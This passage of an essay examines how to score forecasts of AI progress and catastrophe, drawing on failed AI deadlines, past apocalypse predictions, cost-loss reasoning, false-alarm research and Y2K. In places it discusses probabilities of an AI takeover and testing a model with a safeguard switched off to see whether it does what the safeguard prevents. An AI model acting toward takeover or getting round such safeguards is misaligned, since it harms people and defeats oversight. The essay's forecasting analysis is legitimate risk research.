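Ordinary researchers were more cautious than their famous colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. More than half chose a period that has since ended without human-level AI. But nobody asked how confident they were, and the largest group, the 42%, has not been wrong so far. Armstrong and Sotala's method counts a survey like this as one prediction, the same as one person's claim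 in a magazine.

Past forecasters also influenced one another. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. If members of a group share a false assumption, their forecasts will tend to fail together. Many of the first AI scientists, for example, believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. If twenty forecasts based on that belief fail, they should count as closer to one failure than to twenty.

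Today's forecasters have evidence those scientists lacked. In 1960 nobody had a machine that could hold a conversation, and anyone predicting human-level AI had to guess how hard almost every part of the problem would be. Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do and how quickly they improve. The failed forecasts of the 1960s are therefore weak evidence about forecasts made in 2026.

This reply needs some care, because Simon's generation also thought it had good evidence, in programs that proved theorems and learned to play games. A record of correct predictions about the path of AI progress, made before the results came in, would strengthen the reply, and some current forecasters have at least the beginnings of one. But today's forecasters influence one another, and many of them belong to a few overlapping groups in and around the AI companies. If their shared assumptions are wrong,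 future critics will be able to compile another long list of failed forecasts that all came from the same mistake.

### The parade of apocalypses

A broader version of the argument covers predicted disasters of every kind. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, reviews a century of them. After the First World War, many people expected new weapons to end civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Landau-Taylor thinks the public has an appetite for such stories but loses interest in each after twenty or thirty years, without ever deciding that it was false.

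The list has eight apocalypses predicted before AI, and none has ended civilisation. If each had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of eight failures would be 0.4%. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of eight failures would be 43%. The list is therefore strong evidence against believing whatever apocalypse is popular, but it is hardly evidence on whether such predictions come true one time in ten or never. Most of the AI forecasters discussed here put the risk over the next year at 10–20% or less, and the list can't refute those estimates.

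Even eight is too many to count as separate trials, because three of them are about what would happen after a large nuclear war, and no such war has happened. Its absence isn't evidence about nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor gives other reasons for doubting nuclear winter, including a proper piece of evidence from 2017, when smoke from Canadian wildfires cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models had predicted.

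Scoring should also take severity into account. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War, and the war killed around 7% of Europe's population. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, but someone who had listened to him would have been better prepared than someone who expected peace.

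Like the lists of missed AI deadlines, Landau-Taylor's history covers only failed alarms, so it leaves out events that came sooner than expected. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American scientists, generals and politicians all misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one in 1949, only four years after Hiroshima.

Mueller found that public fear of nuclear war followed political tension instead of the size or accuracy of the arsenals. Fear faded in the 1960s and again after the Cold War, although both sides could still destroy each other. This suggests a way to check individual forecasters. Someone tracking a real danger should change her hazard estimate when relevant evidence arrives, and should be able to identify that evidence. If her estimate rises and falls with the tone of the news, her forecasts are worth little, whether or not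 the disaster happens.

Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs its own evaluation. He also complains that careful thinkers hedge so that nobody can prove them wrong, citing the *AI 2027* authors' note about their median dates. This seems unfair, because we can score a median.

### Confident "not soon" claims

People who say "not soon" can fail the same kind of test. For a "soon" forecaster, we calculate the probability she gave to the event not having happened by now. For a sceptic, we calculate the probability he gave to the event happening as early as it did, which is one minus the same product. He fails if the event happens while his accumulated hazard is still below about 0.05. Someone who gives 1% a year fails if the event happens within five years, and someone who gives 0.1% a year fails if it happens within 51.

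Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody has failed by doubting it, but some sceptical forecasts about AI milestones have failed. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI did reach it, and since 2.3% is below the 5% line, that forecast fails. The experts' forecast of 8.6% was also bad, but it passes.

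The AI researchers who predicted in December 2024 when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics did little better. Their median forecast was about 2054, and the solution came in September 2026. Assuming a constant hazard, that median implies only a 4% chance of a solution by then, so the median researcher narrowly fails. If the researchers had expected the hazard to rise over time, the chance would be lower still. Todd, who gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, passes but expected fast progress.

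These sceptics are entitled to the same excuses as the enthusiasts. The superforecasters answered many questions, and events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen. The researchers' figure is a median, and some of them expected a solution much sooner. A sceptic can also be wrong about a milestone but right about the main question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was too pessimistic about computer chess in the 1960s, but he was right that the AI researchers of his day were far too optimistic.

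Sceptics have their own version of the sliding deadline. A critic says AI won't be able to do some task for many years. When AI does it sooner, he says the task never required real intelligence and names another. Suppose he gives AI a 10% chance of passing each of five tests within two years, and it passes them all. If the tests are independent, the chance of this on his own view was 1 in 100,000, the same as for the enthusiast who missed five calls at 90%. If a single new model passed all five, the passes are closer to one surprise than to five, and the chance could be as high as 10%. The enthusiast can't use this excuse if her five calls covered separate periods, because she could see that each had failed before making the next.

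## False alarms, prevention and the value of a warning

The scores described so far measure accuracy. Whether people should act on a warning also depends on what they would give up by taking the precaution and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. If the chance of the event is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

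*p* > *C*/*L*

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to the fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and an attack would cost $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If his probabilities are accurate, as many as 90% of his alarms could be false, but the villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms.

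The same reasoning works for a warning that comes every year. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a flood each year. Temporary barriers cost $1 million a year and would prevent $20 million of damage if a flood came, so they are worth putting up whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. Over ten years the town spends $10 million on barriers, while doing nothing would cost it $20 million on average. Acting on every warning therefore saves $10 million on average, even though nine in ten warnings are false alarms. But there is a 35% chance of no flood in those ten years. The town would then have spent $10 million without preventing any damage, and many residents would conclude that the warnings had been a mistake.

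If the precaution might fail, and only lowers the chance of the event from *p* to *p*′, it is worth taking when (*p* − *p*′)*L* is greater than *C*. Barriers that would hold back only four floods in ten would save the town $0.8 million a year on average, which is less than they cost.

This adjustment is important for AI because the loss from human extinction is so large that the simple rule would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. The harder question is how much a particular precaution would reduce the risk. A pause that only the most careful companies observed might even increase it.

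Volcanoes provide a more realistic test of the rule. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, estimated the effect of officials acting on a computer model's forecasts. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, closing the trails at each alert would have cut losses by about 90%, even with 40 false alarms for a single eruption. The closures were worthwhile despite so many false alarms because closing trails costs little. The estimate depends, however, on officials acting in time at every alert and hikers obeying.

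At Ruapehu in New Zealand, by contrast, the precautions cost more than doing nothing over the 14 years studied, because neither of the two eruptions hurt anyone. Ardid and colleagues still estimate that precautions there would cut losses by more than 40% on average. They note that a long period without a disaster may only be luck.

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

A warning that people ignore is worth nothing, so a full calculation has to include how each false alarm changes people's response to the next warning. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this by threatening people with painful electric shocks and then cancelling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warning system less credible. The article also describes Carnation, a small American town where the siren for a nearby dam went off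 by mistake eight times in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and found nobody else coming.

Tornadoes are the best-studied case, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. The data do not show whether people in those areas ignored the warnings.

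Surveys that asked people what they did after tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a warning for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Each extra ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds that someone had taken protective action by about 18%. Lim, Liu and Egnoto analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found no such effect. Their margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 6% for each ten points, so the two results conflict even after allowing for that error. Trainor's interviews probably measured behaviour better, because people were recalling a recent warning. Lim's surveys were much larger but covered only one region, where nearly all warnings are false.

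Both studies found that people have little idea how often their local warnings are false. In Lim's surveys, people estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, but the true average for their counties was nearly 90%. So if false alarms change behaviour, they do so without people knowing the true rate.

Newer research from Japan has not settled the matter:

- Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found more deaths, injuries and property losses in the 2018 floods where false-alarm ratios were higher. They studied 127 municipalities but had ratios only for the four prefectures containing them, so any other difference between the prefectures could explain the result.
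- *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports on 419 residents who received a heavy-rain warning in 2023. Those who thought false alarms were common were not significantly less likely to protect themselves.
- Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not come.

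Experimental results are also mixed. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing false alarms did not significantly increase compliance with winter weather warnings. In a 2023 online experiment described in Nautilus, people spent less on protection when their forecasts often gave false alarms, but spent more when the forecasts often missed dangerous seasons, even if the forecast said they were safe. Missed disasters can therefore damage trust in reassuring forecasts.

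People can also tire of warnings for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study responses to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People took shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened as the war went on, and the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. Even so, the study estimates that responses to the alerts prevented 35–45% of casualties, and that another 8–15% of casualties in the later periods would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

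False alarms probably make some people less responsive, but the effect is too inconsistent to justify keeping quiet about a serious risk. Explaining a false alarm may also reduce the damage. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises that a single false alarm usually does not weaken the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, although repeated ones are different. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. After a tornado warning, people need to shelter for perhaps half an hour, whereas those who warn about AI usually want people to support a law or a change in how companies behave, possibly for years.

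### Should forecasters warn less often?

If false alarms reduce the response, it can make sense to set the warning threshold above *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith show this with a simple model in which forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, so if the forecaster warns at 10%, only 10% of people respond. The last column below is calculated from their formula.

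| Warn when the chance is above | Warnings that are false | People who respond | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 17% |

The best probability threshold for issuing a warning is 1/√3, or about 58%, even though protection is so cheap that everyone should act on a far smaller risk. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. People trust warnings more when the threshold is higher, but the forecaster then gives no warning of many disasters.

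This is poor guidance for AI, because few forecasters ever give a catastrophe a probability near 58%. When Roulston and Smith assumed that high probabilities were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced total costs by less than 5%. Under those assumptions, people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never come. A forecaster who puts the risk of an AI takeover at 10% a year, but warns only when it reaches 58%, may never give a warning.

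Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability and letting others decide what to do. A forecaster who announces only "danger" or "no danger" has made assumptions about other people's costs and their patience with false alarms. Probabilities also make it easier to explain why a warning did not come true. Even the 37% alert at Parkfield in 1992 was more likely than not to be a false alarm. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite evidence that people make better decisions with probabilities than with only a best guess, though their decisions are still not optimal.

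Listeners may still ignore the stated probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, even though he had said there was a 95% chance of no wolf.

### Did the warnings help the AI companies?

Marcus thinks people who warn that AGI is near have sped AI up, though they wanted to slow it down, by giving AI companies free publicity and helping persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He suspects that this partly explains why Pete Hegseth, as US defence secretary, pressed Anthropic so hard to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. He also fears that when AGI does arrive, people will have heard too many warnings to listen.

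Jones shares this last worry. When someone warns of a new AI catastrophe, he says, he can't tell whether the danger is real or a company is about to sell shares. Yet he takes seriously the risk that AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Like Marcus, he objects to how people warn about AI but doesn't think AI is safe.

The claim about publicity would hold even if the forecasts were right, because an accurate prediction that AGI is two years away could attract as much investment as a false one. If Marcus is right, the warning itself causes this harm, and anyone deciding whether to speak should include it in *C*. But he does not estimate how much of the companies' growth came from the warnings, and there are other explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn more than $100 billion a year between them, and their own executives promised AGI independently of their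 critics. The warnings may have contributed, but it is hard to believe they were the main cause.

Defenders of the warnings reply that critics often treat calls for precaution as failed predictions. For example, some critics mock OpenAI for withholding its early language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. But the company was worried about misuse such as misinformation, and had not predicted that GPT-2 would cause a catastrophe. Defenders also doubt that telling customers a product might kill them is good marketing. When Thomas Edison stirred up fear of electricity in the 1880s, he aimed it at his competitor's alternating current and said his own direct current was safe.

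The defenders are right that a policy proposal isn't a prediction, but it usually relies on one. Suppose a law meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster would cost $10 billion. By the cost–loss rule, the law is worth passing only if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Its supporters have to believe it would do so, and critics can fairly ask them why.

Some proposals look excessive by this standard. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Developers who could not show that a model was trustworthy would have had to stop work on it or even withdraw it. Companies had already released models above that threshold, and none caused a catastrophe. This suggests that The Future Society overestimated the danger from models of that size or underestimated the burden of the rules, although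 it does not count as a missed forecast.

### Warnings that prevent the disaster

Some warnings fail to come true because people act on them. In the 1990s many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might have behaved as if it were 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing the problem, known as Y2K, and governments spent billions. The United States and Russia worked together to keep faulty early-warning systems from triggering a nuclear launch. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people now often cite Y2K as a panic over nothing.

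To score such a warning fairly, we need to know what the forecaster expected people to do about it. Suppose that in 1996 an invented forecaster gives a 40% chance of widespread computer failures if nobody makes repairs, and a 2% chance if people do. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that they will. Her overall probability of widespread failures is therefore

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

People make the repairs and the failures do not happen. Here is how her forecasts score.

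| Forecast | Probability of failures | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody makes repairs | 40% | Void, because people made them |
| If people make repairs | 2% | −0.02 |
| Overall | 5.8% | −0.06 |

If she had announced only "a 40% chance of widespread failures", her log score would have been −0.51. That penalty would be fair, because she expected the repairs and left them out of her forecast. But if she had said "a 40% chance if nothing is done", the quiet New Year would not count against her.

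Scoring only unconditional forecasts also gives forecasters a reason to want their warnings ignored. Someone who announces a 90% risk gets a log score of −2.30 if her warning persuades people to prevent the disaster, but a better score of −0.11 if they ignore it and the disaster happens. She can avoid this problem by stating one probability of disaster if people act and another if they don't.

Forecasts about AI need the same treatment, because governments and companies may respond to them. Christiano gave about a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years if companies take no proactive steps, which is roughly the right form. But that condition is ambiguous, because AI companies already take some precautions. A clearer condition would be "if companies take no more precautions than they did in December 2026", followed by a list of changes that would count as more.

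### When can a forecaster say that prevention worked?

A conditional forecast gives the forecaster an easy excuse when a disaster fails to happen, because she can say that people prevented it. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of widespread Y2K failures at 2% with or without repairs. He and the forecaster would both have given a 98% chance of no widespread failures if people made the repairs, so the quiet New Year favours neither of them. It does not show that her warning was wrong or that the repairs were necessary.

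To claim that prevention worked, she needs evidence about what would have happened without it. For Y2K, some of this evidence was easy to get, because engineers could set the clock on an unrepaired computer forward to 2000 and see whether it failed. Comparisons with companies that ignored the problem also help. Suppose ten similar ones had no serious failures. If their risks were independent, the chance of this would be 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) on her forecast and 82% on the sceptic's, so the result would favour the sceptic's forecast by a ratio of about 135.

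Sceptics make a similar argument about whole countries. Italy, for example, prepared late and spent relatively little, yet had few serious problems. This is some evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared, but it is weaker than the example of the ten companies, because countries that did little themselves still benefited from software that suppliers had repaired elsewhere, and some relied less on computers. The repairs clearly fixed real faults, but it is much less certain that they prevented a global disaster.

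The Ukrainian study had better evidence because it covered thousands of alerts at different times. Researchers could compare how people moved after each one and estimate how many casualties their responses had prevented. Nobody can make the same comparison for an AI catastrophe, because there is only one world in which to develop transformative AI. Researchers can still look for signs that a particular precaution matters. They could run a model in a sealed test environment with a safeguard switched off and see whether it does what the safeguard is meant to stop. They could also compare how often serious incidents happen at companies with stronger and weaker precautions. Such evidence would support a claim that the precautions reduced the risk of smaller accidents, but whether they also reduced the risk of extinction would still be a matter of judgement.

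A forecaster should also say beforehand which precautions would be enough. Suppose she says in 2026 that the companies' precautions are far too weak and that there is a 50% chance of a takeover by the end of 2029 unless they improve. If they do not improve and no takeover happens, she can't credit those precautions with preventing it. Her condition was met, so her forecast gets a log score of −0.69, and a sceptic who gave a 3% chance on the same condition gets −0.03.
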